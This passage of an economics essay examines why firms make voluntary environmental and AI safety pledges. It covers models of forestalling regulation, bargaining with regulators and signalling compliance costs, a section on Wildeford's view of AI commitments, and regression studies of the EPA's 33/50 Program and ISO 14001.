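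Citizens can do better than break even when the outcome of a campaign is uncertain. If a bill has an 80 per cent chance of passing and firms have done nothing, a campaign is worth 8 − 4 = 4 to citizens. If firms have already cut some pollution, citizens who campaign keep that abatement even if the bill fails, which makes campaigning more attractive. To prevent a campaign, the industry then has to provide abatement worth 5 to citizens, or about 2.9 units. Citizens end up with 5 instead of 4, and the industry pays 2.9 instead of an expected 8.

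Maxwell and colleagues reach a similar result with a different argument. In their model, voluntary restraint by firms raises the total abatement that citizens could win by lobbying and lowers what they would spend on it. If citizens still choose not to lobby, they must be better off than if firms had done nothing and citizens had lobbied. The result assumes that lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

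They draw two lessons for governments. Competition authorities should let rivals agree on voluntary limits, since firms acting together can hold off a law when firms acting separately cannot. Subsidies for citizens' groups may backfire. If organising becomes too cheap, deterring a campaign may cost firms more than fighting one, so they stop restraining themselves and both sides spend money on a political fight.

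### The test on toxic releases

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, many of them otherwise unregulated. The government first published the figures in June 1989, which made it much easier for citizens to find out who was polluting. If the theory is right, firms should have responded by voluntarily polluting less. Releases of 17 important chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although no law required it. Nobody had collected the data before 1987, so Maxwell and colleagues could not test directly whether disclosure caused the fall.

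They compared states instead. They used the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents, which averaged 2.2, as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Both are conservation groups, so a large membership suggests that people care about pollution and already have an organisation to campaign through. The outcome was the quantity of the 17 chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries that emitted most of them. Pollution might affect how many environmentalists a state has, so they predicted membership from factors such as education and voting and used the predictions in place of the actual numbers.

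In the 1998 working paper, one more conservation group member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate that was lower by 0.018, or about 5 per cent of the average rate of 0.357. This result was significant at the 5 per cent level. The downward trend across all states was larger, at 0.033 a year. Conservation group membership can therefore account for some of the differences between states, but not for most of the national decline.

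The proxy also measures more than the threat of a law. Sierra Club members are potential campaigners, but they are also customers, neighbours and employees, and a company may cut its emissions to keep their good opinion. Maxwell and colleagues cite research by James Hamilton, who found that firms reporting releases lost $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out. Investors may have been expecting new regulation or bad publicity.

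The same problem affects their evidence from the 33/50 Program, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut the 17 chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 42 per cent from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22 per cent for the other chemicals that firms had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme may have signalled a greater threat of federal regulation. But Lyon and Maxwell interviewed current and former EPA officials for *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), and none described regulatory threats as important in creating such programmes. By most accounts, 33/50 began when large polluters, embarrassed by the published figures, asked the agency to recognise cuts they were already making, which sounds more like concern for reputation than an attempt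 to hold off regulation.

### Who pays to hold off a law

So far, this section has treated the industry as a single actor. In practice, holding off regulation is a public good within the industry. Every firm benefits whether or not it contributes, so each is tempted to leave the work to others.

The worked example has ten equal firms. The law would cost each firm 1, and preventing it takes 3.7 units of abatement in total. One firm will not do this alone, since it would spend 3.7 to save 1. Three firms will not do it either, since each would spend about 1.2. Four firms can do it for 0.92 each, slightly less than the law would cost them. None of the four will leave, because the other three would give up and the law would pass. If there were five members, one could leave and the other four would still prevent the law. The pledge therefore settles at four members and six free riders.

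This is a simple version of the argument in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003). The paper's example has two identical firms that each emit 10 units, and a regulator who will impose a tax unless total emissions fall from 20 to 16. If both firms share the cuts, each earns $96. If only one makes them, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. If neither does, the tax leaves each with $64. Each firm earns the most when the other makes the cuts, but would rather make them all itself than pay the tax, so exactly one firm participates. The industry meets the target, but at a higher total cost than if the firms had shared the cuts.

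A pledge of this kind can survive free riding if each member knows that its own departure would bring on the law. Starting one is harder. In the ten-firm example, no firm gains by joining first, so an industry can remain without a pledge. A trade association can help by asking firms to sign on condition that enough others do.

The number of firms a pledge needs depends on how strong the threat of regulation is. If organising costs citizens only 1, the industry must offer 6.8 units and the pledge needs seven of the ten firms instead of four. A pledge is easier to achieve when one firm dominates the industry. A firm with 40 per cent of the industry would pay 4 under the law, so it would rather provide all 3.7 units itself and let its competitors benefit. This fits the French aluminium maker Péchiney, which signed its climate agreement alone.

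Each firm usually restrains itself less when an industry has more firms, because it can free ride on the others. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, show this effect for firms that face possible legislation and choose their own restraint separately. But forestalling may not always be rarer in fragmented industries. Maxwell and colleagues note that the number of firms also affects how strict a law citizens could win, and they cite a study by Arora and Cason that found more voluntary abatement in unconcentrated industries.

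### Bargaining with a regulator

Many pledges come out of talks with officials, who can offer to drop a bill in exchange for a promise. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate knowing that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. With one firm, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to leaving the outcome to the legislature. The firm will generally accept more abatement when legislation is more likely. A strong enough threat can produce the ideal amount of abatement, but doesn't guarantee it. With several firms, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

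In the worked example, the threat of a law determines the range of deals that both sides would accept. Suppose the regulator cares only about citizens' benefits, and a law requiring ten units has a 50 per cent chance of passing if talks fail. The firm expects to pay 5, so it will agree to anything up to five units. The regulator expects benefits of 5, which 2.9 units would also provide, so any deal between 2.9 and 5 units suits both. If the chance of a law rises to 80 per cent, the range moves up to between 5.5 and 8 units. Where they settle within the range depends on bargaining skill.

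A firm might therefore want to weaken the threat before talks begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model of this strategy, the firm first decides how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Depending on the regulator's powers, it then either negotiates an agreement with the firm or goes straight to the legislature. The regulator can make a law more likely through efforts such as gathering evidence and persuading legislators. If the firm has already cut some pollution, a law would achieve less, so the regulator puts in less effort and the law becomes less likely.

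Whether the public gains depends on what else the regulator can do. Suppose abatement of *q* brings benefits of 2*q* and costs the firm *q*². The ideal law sets *q* at 1, and passing it with probability *p* requires effort worth *p*² from the regulator. A firm that does nothing faces a 50 per cent chance of the law. The firm minimises its expected costs by voluntarily abating 0.36, which lowers this chance to 21 per cent.

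| What the regulator can do | Welfare if the firm does nothing first | Welfare if the firm cuts 0.36 first |
|---|---|---|
| Only legislate | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Settle for an agreement, with all the bargaining power | 0.91 | 0.80 |

If the regulator can only legislate, the firm's restraint helps the public, because the regulator could always put in the same effort as before and there would still be some abatement if the bill failed. If the regulator can settle for an agreement, the restraint does harm. It lowers the costs the firm expects if there is no deal, so the firm will agree to only 0.55 units of abatement instead of 0.71.

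A regulator with no bargaining power would get only 0.25 from an agreement, but 0.63 if it ruled out agreements in advance and left the firm facing a possible law. Fleckinger and Glachant find that banning agreements helps the public when the regulator is a weak negotiator and harms it when the regulator is a strong one. They also show that the firm's restraint makes no difference to welfare if the regulator's effort affects only how strict the law is, and not whether it passes.

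They disagree with Maxwell and colleagues about letting firms coordinate. Coordination helps the public if the alternative is a law, because firms then free ride less and restrain themselves more. But if a regulator is about to negotiate with the whole industry, firms that coordinate can choose one member to do nothing before the talks. That firm would lose least if the talks failed, so the terms for the whole industry have to be mild enough for it to accept.

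### Pledges made when no law is near

All of these models depend on a threat of regulation, yet firms often make pledges when legislation looks unlikely. In 2004, the Bush administration opposed mandatory limits on greenhouse gases, but 28 large companies had joined the Chicago Climate Exchange and promised to cut their emissions by 4 per cent by 2006. This is hard to explain if pledges depend on strong threats. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) cites several scholars who believe that voluntary approaches work best when a strong threat accompanies them.

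Some pledges may have little to do with forestalling regulation. Lyon and Maxwell (2000) argue that governments often turn to voluntary programmes because a stronger measure has already failed. In early 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. Business groups organised an alliance of 1,400 lobbies against it, and the White House had withdrawn the plan by June. The climate plan that followed in October relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes.

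Companies joined those programmes for modest practical benefits. Johnson & Johnson, for example, received lighting seminars, a telephone hotline, free software and a database of electric motors. Lyon and Maxwell therefore model a public programme as a small subsidy that a regulator offers when it cannot get a tax through the legislature. A tax does more because it also drives out firms whose profits are smaller than the harm they cause, whereas a firm has to stay in business to collect a subsidy.

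In this model, firms restrain themselves in advance only to prevent a tax, and they have no reason to prevent a subsidy. A government that drops a proposed tax and promises a subsidy instead may therefore lose the restraint that the threat of a tax produced. Timing can also help explain why a firm signed, because a pledge made after a bill was defeated cannot have prevented that bill, although it may still discourage the next one.

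Lyon and Maxwell later offered another reply. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) shows that a remote threat can sometimes produce more restraint than a moderate one. In the simplest version, campaigners value every unit of abatement equally, and firms can deter them with

*M* − *k*/ρ

units, where *M* is what the law would require, *k* is the cost of a campaign and ρ is the probability that the bill passes. A small ρ makes deterrence cheap, so even a slight risk may be worth removing.

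The same pattern appears in the worked example if organising costs 1 and the bill may fail:

| Chance that the bill passes | Abatement needed to deter a campaign | Expected cost of a campaign to the industry | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0, as citizens would not organise | Nothing |
| 12% | 0.9 | 1.2 | Restrains itself |
| 30% | 4.2 | 3.0 | Takes its chances |
| 90% | 6.7 | 9.0 | Restrains itself |

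As an issue grows in importance, an industry might make a cheap early pledge, do little for a while, and then make a much more serious pledge when a law looks almost certain. The period of inaction disappears if organising costs citizens enough. When the cost is 4 instead of 1, the industry prefers to deter a campaign at every probability that would otherwise lead citizens to organise.

Firms may also be unsure how easily campaigners can organise. In one of Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, the law would require 0.5 units, and firms deter a typical group by offering 0.32. When the group is more likely to be unusually well or badly organised, firms raise their offer to 0.37 to deter even the strongest group. In another simulation, where organising is easier, the same uncertainty leads firms to cut their offer from 0.45 to 0.39, because deterring the strongest group would mean doing everything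 the law would require.

This reply only partly works. In both simulations, the threat of a law seems distant only because nobody knows whether campaigners will take up the issue. Once they do, a bill has a 90 per cent chance of passing. If a law has no chance of passing, firms gain nothing by forestalling it, and some other motive must explain the pledge. The theory also becomes harder to refute if a rising threat can lead firms to show either more restraint or less. It can still be refuted, but only with evidence from several features of a pledge taken together.

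### What forestalling predicts

If companies make pledges to hold off regulation, pledges should appear when the threat of regulation grows, such as when a bill gains support, a scandal makes campaigning easier, or officials hint that they will act. A single period with few pledges is weak evidence against this theory, because companies may pledge less when regulation is moderately likely. A burst of pledges just before a vote is better evidence for the theory, but an accident or scandal can both prompt a bill and make companies worry about their reputations, so they might be pledging for either reason.

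A pledge meant to hold off a law should usually require less than the law firms expect, since they would gain little by avoiding the law but doing everything it would require. Bargaining theory supports this. Schmelzer (1997), in *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*, found that when one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can choose any level of emissions, the agreed level is always higher than the efficient one. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, however, firms may go further than the eventual law to save themselves the cost of lobbying. A very strict pledge therefore makes it less likely, but not impossible, that firms are trying to hold off regulation.

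Firms should make less effort as the threat of regulation weakens. If the cost of organising in the worked example rises from 4 to 10, the abatement that firms need to offer drops from 3.7 units to none. Firms will not remove equipment they have already installed, but they can cut staff, skip audits or miss deadlines. Little may stop them, because voluntary agreements are generally not legally binding (Glachant, 2004). Effort should also fall if a law passes anyway, except where the pledge helps firms to comply.

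How soon a company leaves should depend on how important it is to the pledge. A small firm can leave early if the pledge will survive without it, but a large firm should stay until the threat of regulation has passed, because its exit could revive the campaign for regulation. If a dominant company leaves while a serious bill is still pending, it has probably concluded that the pledge cannot stop the bill, or it joined for some other reason.

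## Theory: a pledge as preparation for law

Denicolò (2008) argues in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* that voluntary restraint sometimes leads to a law instead of preventing one, and that some firms want this to happen. The paper uses the case of California, where the Air Resources Board introduced gasoline standards in 1992 that threatened to raise refining costs substantially. The industry's association opposed the standards, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the Board to consider it as the basis for its standards.

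### Learning what works

A nonbinding promise can serve as a trial run for a binding rule. Scholars of international agreements call such promises soft law. Hard law binds the parties, sets precise duties and lets a third party, such as a court, interpret them. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, treat the difference as one of degree. By that measure, a pledge with detailed standards and outside auditors is harder than a page of principles, even if no court can enforce either.

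Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, explain why states often approach binding agreements in small steps. Governments may not know at first how serious a problem is, what their partners can do about it or how people at home will react. A non-binding declaration lets them promise only as much as they are comfortable with and commit to more as they learn. They may add detail to a general agreement, add members to a small one, or make a non-binding one binding.

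Legislators can learn from a company pledge in the same way. Suppose they would require a safety test if it cost less than $5 million per product, but estimates run from $1 million to $20 million. If five firms pledge to run the test and it costs each of them $2 million, the legislators learn that the cost is below their limit. If it costs $15 million, they will probably drop the idea. Learning from a pledge therefore makes a law better informed but does not always make it more likely to pass.

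The comparison with states has limits. A treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it, whereas a legislature can bind companies without their consent. Soft law also does not always lead to hard law, and Shaffer and Pollack quote Abbott and Snidal's view that it is often preferable "on its own terms". Shaffer and Pollack expect soft law to progress smoothly to hard law mainly when the powerful parties agree on who will bear the costs. When those parties disagree, some will promote soft law to weaken existing hard law, as happened in the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

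### Showing the regulator that a rule is affordable

A firm can also inform the government deliberately. In Denicolò's model, two firms make the same product with a dirty technology. The government would require a cleaner technology if it were cheap enough, but only the firms know what it costs. One firm, the leader, can always use the clean technology more cheaply than its rival. The leader can adopt it before there is any law, and the government then decides whether to require it of both firms.

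The table uses the numbers from one of Denicolò's examples, rescaled so that each firm earns 100 when both use the dirty technology.

| Situation | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use the dirty technology | 100 | 100 |
| Leader goes clean alone, clean technology cheap | 100 | 100 |
| Leader goes clean alone, clean technology expensive | 56 | 127 |
| Law requires clean technology, which is cheap | 156 | 25 |
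| Law requires clean technology, which is expensive | 127 | 14 |

The leader profits from the law whether compliance is cheap or expensive, so the government cannot trust its claim that compliance is cheap. Early adoption is more convincing. If the clean technology is cheap, the leader loses nothing by adopting it early. If it is expensive, the leader gives up 44 in profit before the law to gain 27 under it, which is worthwhile only if profits under the law count for at least 1.65 times as much as profits before it. Below that level, only a leader with low costs adopts early, so the government is right to regulate when it sees early adoption.

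If the law will last a long time, a leader with high costs may bluff by adopting the clean technology early. Suppose profits under the law count double. The government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is cheap, and it would regulate only if it thought the chance was above 50 per cent. A high-cost leader then adopts early a quarter of the time, so half of all early adopters are bluffing. The government can no longer tell whether a law is worthwhile, and it regulates after 82 per cent of early adoptions. In about one in six of all cases, it passes a law that does more harm than good. In another equilibrium, nobody adopts early and the government never regulates, but Denicolò considers this less reasonable.

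This kind of signal shows the government what a rule would cost, rather than showing customers which firms are careful, so it can work for factory processes and industrial materials that the public never sees. Unlike forestalling, it does not depend on restraint that is hard to reverse. A leader hoping for a law would rather be able to go back, because otherwise it is stuck with the more expensive technology if the law never comes.

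Denicolò acknowledges that the conditions are restrictive. The government must be unwilling to regulate based on what it already knows, and the rule must be worth having only if compliance is cheap. The leader also needs a large cost advantage over its rival, which in this example must exceed what the clean technology costs the leader.

Denicolò's other case is DuPont, which made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). By the mid-1980s, it had left an alliance of CFC producers and begun lobbying for tighter regulation. It held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power once the rules changed. Arco and DuPont both wanted a stricter law, but their cases are weaker evidence of signalling because the firms lobbied openly and the regulators may have acted for other reasons.

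### Burdening rivals and shaping the standard

A law that raises every firm's costs can still raise one firm's profits if its rivals' costs rise more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". Prakash, drawing on work by the economist Barrett and others, applies the idea to pledges, suggesting that if voluntary standards lead to strict regulation, technologically advanced firms could make it more expensive for rivals to enter the market.

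An established firm may benefit from a law requiring clean technology even if it has no technological advantage. In another of Denicolò's examples, a single firm faces a possible competitor that would have to pay a fixed cost to enter the market. If the established firm's profit alone with the dirty technology is scaled to 100, it would earn 44 if the competitor entered. Under the law, it would earn 77, but entry would no longer be profitable. The law is therefore worth about 32 to the firm in each period when it would otherwise have faced competition.

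An early mover also has reason to want the law to match what it already does. A company that has built its testing around one method would have to pay to change it if the law required another. But it may not want the law to be strict. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two firms that sell products of different quality. If the high-quality firm can commit itself before the regulator sets a minimum standard, the regulator chooses a weaker standard and the public is worse off.

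*Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), an earlier version of the paper, helps explain why a weaker standard would suit the firm. It found that a minimum standard normally leads both firms to improve their products and lower their prices. Consumers gain, but the products become more alike, so price competition intensifies and industry profits fall. After the leading firm commits early, the regulator probably settles for a weaker standard because a stricter one can no longer push that firm to improve.

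The kind of law an early mover wants therefore depends on how it competes. Denicolò's leader sells the same product as its rival and gains when the rival's costs go up. The high-quality firm in the other model earns more because its product is better, and a strict law would narrow the difference in quality. A company whose customers pay extra for safety may therefore prefer a mild law, while one whose customers hardly notice safety could gain from a strict law that it can meet cheaply.

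### How membership can change a firm's interests

Joining a pledge can give a firm an advantage over its rivals that it didn't have before. In the forestalling example with ten equal firms, four members each spent 0.92 to prevent a law that would have cost every firm 1. If they spent it on equipment that the law would give them credit for, the law would cost each member only another 0.08, while each of the six free riders would still pay the full 1. The members would then have little to lose from the law, and they might gain if it stopped competitors from undercutting them. Firms that joined a pledge to hold off regulation can therefore become willing to accept it.

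This argument works best for spending that a firm can't recover. A member can save yearly costs, such as audit fees, by leaving the pledge. It will then prefer a law only if leaving would harm its reputation or if binding its competitors is worth more than the savings.

Some scholars think that cooperation can also change what the participants want. Shaffer and Pollack describe a constructivist school in international relations, which holds that states form their interests partly by dealing with one another and that soft law helps them develop shared norms. Similarly, safety staff hired to carry out a company's pledge might come to see its standards as the minimum for any firm. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this change from an economic one, because in both cases members would start asking for rules that bind everyone.

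### Wildeford's argument about AI

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford argues for pledges as a step toward regulation. Writing from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, he describes a cycle that starts with one company's policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments and companies then agree on broader commitments, like those made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. As companies work out how to meet them, the practices that work become industry best practice. If too few companies follow it, or if it isn't good enough, legislators can turn it into law and add requirements.

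Wildeford cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations and these later became the foundation for federal rules. He also describes how a practice can gain legal force without a new statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a widespread safety practice can become evidence of what reasonable care requires. The practice need not be universal, so a company might not escape that standard by refusing to sign.

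Wildeford himself raises serious objections. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI abilities have improved greatly within two or three years. Companies that cut corners can gain an advantage over those that keep their promises, and a catastrophic failure might leave no chance to learn from it. He concludes that pledges are a useful beginning but will probably have to become binding.

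This argument is mainly about how governments should use pledges, and companies might sign for different reasons. In Wildeford's cycle, legislators act when voluntary practice falls short, so a pledge that every company kept might never become law. That outcome would also suit a firm that had signed to avoid regulation.

### When firms see the law coming

If companies expect a pledge to become law, they have reason to be careful about what they sign. Advocates of soft law say it allows more ambitious promises because nobody has to worry about enforcement. A firm might pledge $4 million a year for safety if it could cut the budget in a bad year, but accept only $2 million as a permanent legal duty. Once it expects the pledge to become law, it will push to set the amount at $2 million. Shaffer and Pollack describe a similar effect among states, where tying soft law to binding rules makes bargaining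 more strategic and makes it harder to build consensus by sharing information. Firms may also exaggerate their costs if they know that legislators are watching, which makes the pledge less informative.

A firm with high compliance costs may join a pledge to weaken it if the sponsor lets signatories negotiate the text. If the text is already fixed, the firm has more reason to refuse, since signing would suggest that the standards are practical for firms like itself.

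Even firms that can comply cheaply may hold back from voluntary action. According to Maxwell's *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, a low-cost firm that does a lot makes regulation less likely, but it also reveals that it could do more, so it may face stricter enforcement if a law passes. If it does as little as everyone else, it can still hope for lenient treatment.

Suppose a law has a 50 per cent chance of passing if a firm hides its low costs, and would then cost the firm $4 million, for an expected cost of $2 million. If the firm reveals its low costs, the law would cost it $8 million. Revealing them therefore pays only if it brings the chance of a law below 25 per cent, even if the restraint itself is free. Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, also account for free riding, since the firm would bear the risk of a costlier law alone but share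 the benefit with its whole industry.

In Denicolò's model, the leader willingly reveals its low costs because the law applies equally to both firms and hurts its rival more. But in Maxwell's model, the firm hides its low costs because officials can demand more from firms that find compliance easy. Low-cost firms should therefore be more willing to sign a pledge if they expect it to become a uniform rule than if they expect officials to set terms for each firm separately.

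A law copied from a pledge may also be weaker than one legislators would write from scratch, because the firms chose what to promise. It can still be the better choice if it is more likely to pass. In the earlier example, ten units of abatement were worth 10 to citizens, and by the same formula three units are worth 5.1. If a three-unit law based on a pledge has a 90 per cent chance of passing, its expected value is about 4.6. A ten-unit law has a higher expected value only if its chance of passing is above about 46 per cent.

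### Opposing one law and supporting another

A company can try to block a strict law while welcoming a mild one. Suppose it has already spent $4 million to meet a pledge. A mild bill would require every firm to do the same, and a strict bill would require each to spend $10 million in total. The mild law would cost the company nothing more and raise its profits by, say, $1 million, because its competitors would have to catch up. The strict law would cost it another $6 million. The company would therefore prefer the mild law to no law, and no law to the strict one.

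Passing the mild law might also reduce the chance of the strict one from 30 to 10 per cent, which would save the company another $1.2 million on average. In that case, more than half of what the company gains by supporting the mild bill would come from making the strict one less likely. A mild national law that overrode stricter state laws would protect it further.

### Telling preparation from forestalling

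A law that follows a pledge could fit either explanation. Firms did more than the rules required before Congress passed the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987 and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Lutz and colleagues, whom Denicolò quotes on these cases, found it hard to tell whether the firms were trying to shape the standards or getting ready for them. The firms may also have tried to prevent the laws and failed, or succeeded in making them milder.

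Companies' lobbying is more informative. Firms that signed to prepare for a law should support bills close to the pledge, while firms that signed to avoid a law should oppose such bills unless something stricter is likely to pass. The best test is therefore whether a signatory supports a mild bill when no strict one is likely to pass. If firms are preparing for law, the industry should also divide, with leaders breaking from their trade association as Arco and DuPont did, whereas most models of forestalling assume that firms' interests are aligned.

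If pledges are preparation for law, later statutes are likely to contain their definitions, thresholds and procedures. The AI laws of California and New York are obvious places to check. But legislators short of time may copy whatever text is available, so borrowed wording is better evidence of a pledge's influence than of why companies signed it.

Which firms refuse should also depend on what they expect the pledge to do. If they expect it to become law, those with high compliance costs should be the most likely to stay out, apart from any that join to weaken the text. If they expect it to prevent a law, even firms that could comply cheaply may stay out and free ride on those that join.

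## Statistical studies of which firms join and what they gain

Most statistical studies of joining use regression to estimate how much each trait of a firm matters when the others stay the same. If firms that government inspectors visit often are more likely to join than similar firms with few visits, they may be joining partly to please the inspectors.

Much of this research concerns the 33/50 Program, in which the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Joining was unusually easy, according to *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008). A manager sent the agency a short letter promising to cut at least one of the chemicals by any amount, and the agency supplied a one-paragraph sample. The company received a certificate, and the EPA did not check whether it kept the promise.

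Even so, only about 1,300 companies joined, out of at least 8,000 that the EPA invited. The agency first approached about 500 companies with the largest releases, and 64 per cent of them joined. Only about 13 per cent of the smaller polluters that it invited later did so, probably because a certificate was worth little to a firm whose pollution nobody was watching.

### Customers and public recognition

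Arora and Cason (1995), in *An Experiment in Voluntary Environmental Regulation*, found that the firms most likely to join 33/50 were large, had substantial releases and belonged to industries not dominated by a few companies. In *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, Arora and Cason (1996) reported that firms also joined more often in industries with more consumer contact, and concluded that public recognition was the key to making such programmes work.

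Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical firms joined both for public recognition and to avoid legal liability and the cost of complying with mandatory rules. Joining lowered a firm's current return on investment but raised its expected long-run profits. This pattern is equally consistent with a firm investing in its reputation and a firm spending money now to avoid a costly law later.

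The evidence about consumers weakened when researchers accounted for more motives. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, compared 165 manufacturers that joined 33/50 with 160 that did not. Of those that joined, 66 per cent sold directly to consumers, against 63 per cent of the rest, and the regression showed no significant effect of selling to consumers. They also tested whether fear of a boycott led firms to join. Firms in industries where campaigners were boycotting some product were more likely to join, but this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only in the model with the most variables.

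None of the firms in the sample faced a boycott, so the measure reflects little more than which industries campaigners disliked. It also overlaps with consumer contact, because campaigners need products that shoppers can refuse to buy. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Consumers could matter to firms mainly because they can punish a company, and much less because they will pay extra for products from a clean one.

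Some shoppers seem willing to reward a firm for belonging to a programme. Potoski and Prakash cite an experiment by Hainmueller and Hiscox in which women were more likely to buy clothes after learning that the makers belonged to a programme to reduce water pollution. The information had no effect on men or on people shopping in outlet stores.

Business customers may influence the decision to join more than shoppers do. In earlier work on ISO 14001, Prakash and Potoski found that firms in exporting countries were more likely to join if many firms in the countries they sold to had already joined. This supports the idea that a pledge is most useful to firms with few other ways to prove themselves. But firms in countries that trade heavily with one another may also copy each other's management practices for reasons unrelated to customers.

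### Regulators as a threat and as a source of favours

Innes and Sam focused mainly on a different audience, the government officials who enforce existing law. Firms that joined 33/50 had much more prior contact with these officials than firms that stayed out.

| Average firm before the programme | Joined | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution inspections, 1989–90 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
| Share with an enforcement action, 1989–90 | 42% | 10% |
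| Toxic waste sites for which it might have to pay | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Employees | 34,400 | 5,000 |
| Sierra Club members per thousand residents in its home states | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Much of this gap reflects size, because a company with seven times as many employees usually has more plants to inspect. But the pattern remained when Innes and Sam adjusted for employees, releases and other traits. A recent enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 50 percent. This result is easier to interpret than the one for inspections, because the number of inspections may still partly reflect how many plants a firm had.

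Members also seem to have been rewarded with less regulatory scrutiny, even though the EPA had said publicly that the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no special treatment. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced inspections at a firm's plants by 26 to 37 per cent, depending on the model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. These estimates account for members' lower releases.

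Innes and Sam infer that firms joined because they expected this leniency. The firms with the most to gain from it did join most often, but nobody could have known in 1991 how inspectors would behave in 1995. Inspectors may also have visited members less because those firms had improved their management in ways the data on releases did not capture. Another study of 33/50, by Gamper-Rabindran, which Coglianese and Nash cite, gives the inference some support. It found that chemical plants were more likely to join if the EPA had recently inspected them.

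Unlike forestalling regulation, this kind of leniency leaves the law as it is and goes only to members, so a firm cannot free ride on rivals that join. In that respect it resembles the club good of a shared reputation, with regulators as the audience.

The evidence for forestalling itself is weaker. Innes and Sam followed Maxwell and colleagues in using Sierra Club membership to measure how easily citizens could campaign for a law. As the table shows, firms that joined came from states with slightly fewer Sierra Club members, though the difference was not significant. Sierra Club membership had the expected positive effect on joining only after Innes and Sam adjusted for other traits, and the effect shrank as a firm's releases rose. For a firm in states with average Sierra Club membership, the published coefficients imply that the effect falls to zero when the firm's releases are about those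 of the average participating firm. This fits the theory poorly, because campaigners would be most likely to target heavy polluters.

The study also provides some evidence on whether firms that want a stricter law to burden their rivals are more likely to join. Such firms would be expected to invest heavily in research and belong to industries with few competitors. Research spending weakly predicted joining, but industry concentration had no clear effect. Even the link with research spending is ambiguous, because research also makes it cheaper to cut pollution.

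Firms that later joined 33/50 had cut their releases by 18.5 per cent between 1988 and 1990, while firms that stayed out had cut theirs by 35.5 per cent. The programme began in 1991 but the EPA measured progress from 1988, which raised the suspicion that firms joined to get credit for cuts they had already made. The figures do not support this as a general explanation. Firms could still have been promising cuts that the law was about to require. Coglianese and Nash report that between 1988 and 1991 the EPA proposed or issued rules aimed at reducing almost all of the 17 chemicals.

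### Who joined ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is more demanding than 33/50. Setting up the required management system and paying for an outside audit can cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. By the end of 2001, 151 of them, or 4 per cent, had joined.

In this study too, facilities were more likely to join if regulators inspected them often. The predicted chance that an otherwise average facility would join was 1.9 per cent if its number of inspections was one standard deviation below the average and 2.6 per cent if it was one standard deviation above. Facilities also joined more often in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants. Fines, past enforcement actions and laws protecting firms that audit themselves made no clear difference. A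 litigious state climate had no significant effect in the estimates, although the article's discussion lists it as a reason for joining.

Local residents had a larger effect on joining than inspectors did. The chance of joining was 1.6 per cent where few residents had finished high school and 3 per cent where many had. Educated residents may better understand what the certificate means, or they may demand cleaner air. The number of environmental group members in the state had no significant effect, which is another reason to doubt that such membership reliably measures a threat that firms respond to.

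Facilities that had always complied with air pollution law had about a 1 per cent chance of joining ISO 14001, as did facilities that had never complied. For those out of compliance about half the time, the chance was nearly twice as high. Joining was therefore not purely a signal of existing quality, or the best performers would have been the most likely to join. ISO 14001 appealed most to facilities that had a reputation to repair and a realistic chance of repairing it. Facilities with perfect records perhaps had no need to prove anything more to regulators.

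Potoski and Prakash estimate that joining reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Before adjustment, the gap was only about one point, with members out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and other facilities 12.5 per cent. The larger estimate therefore depends on statistical adjustments, including one for the unmeasured traits that led facilities to join. If that estimate is right, members did not join merely to advertise what they were already doing.

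Interviews with managers at three certified facilities support the view that regulators and business partners were the main audience for certification. Only one manager described it as a signal to consumers. Another said it showed suppliers and vendors that the firm paid attention to the environment, but doubted that most consumers would recognise it. All nine regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed regarded ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment.

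### Shareholders and threatened rules

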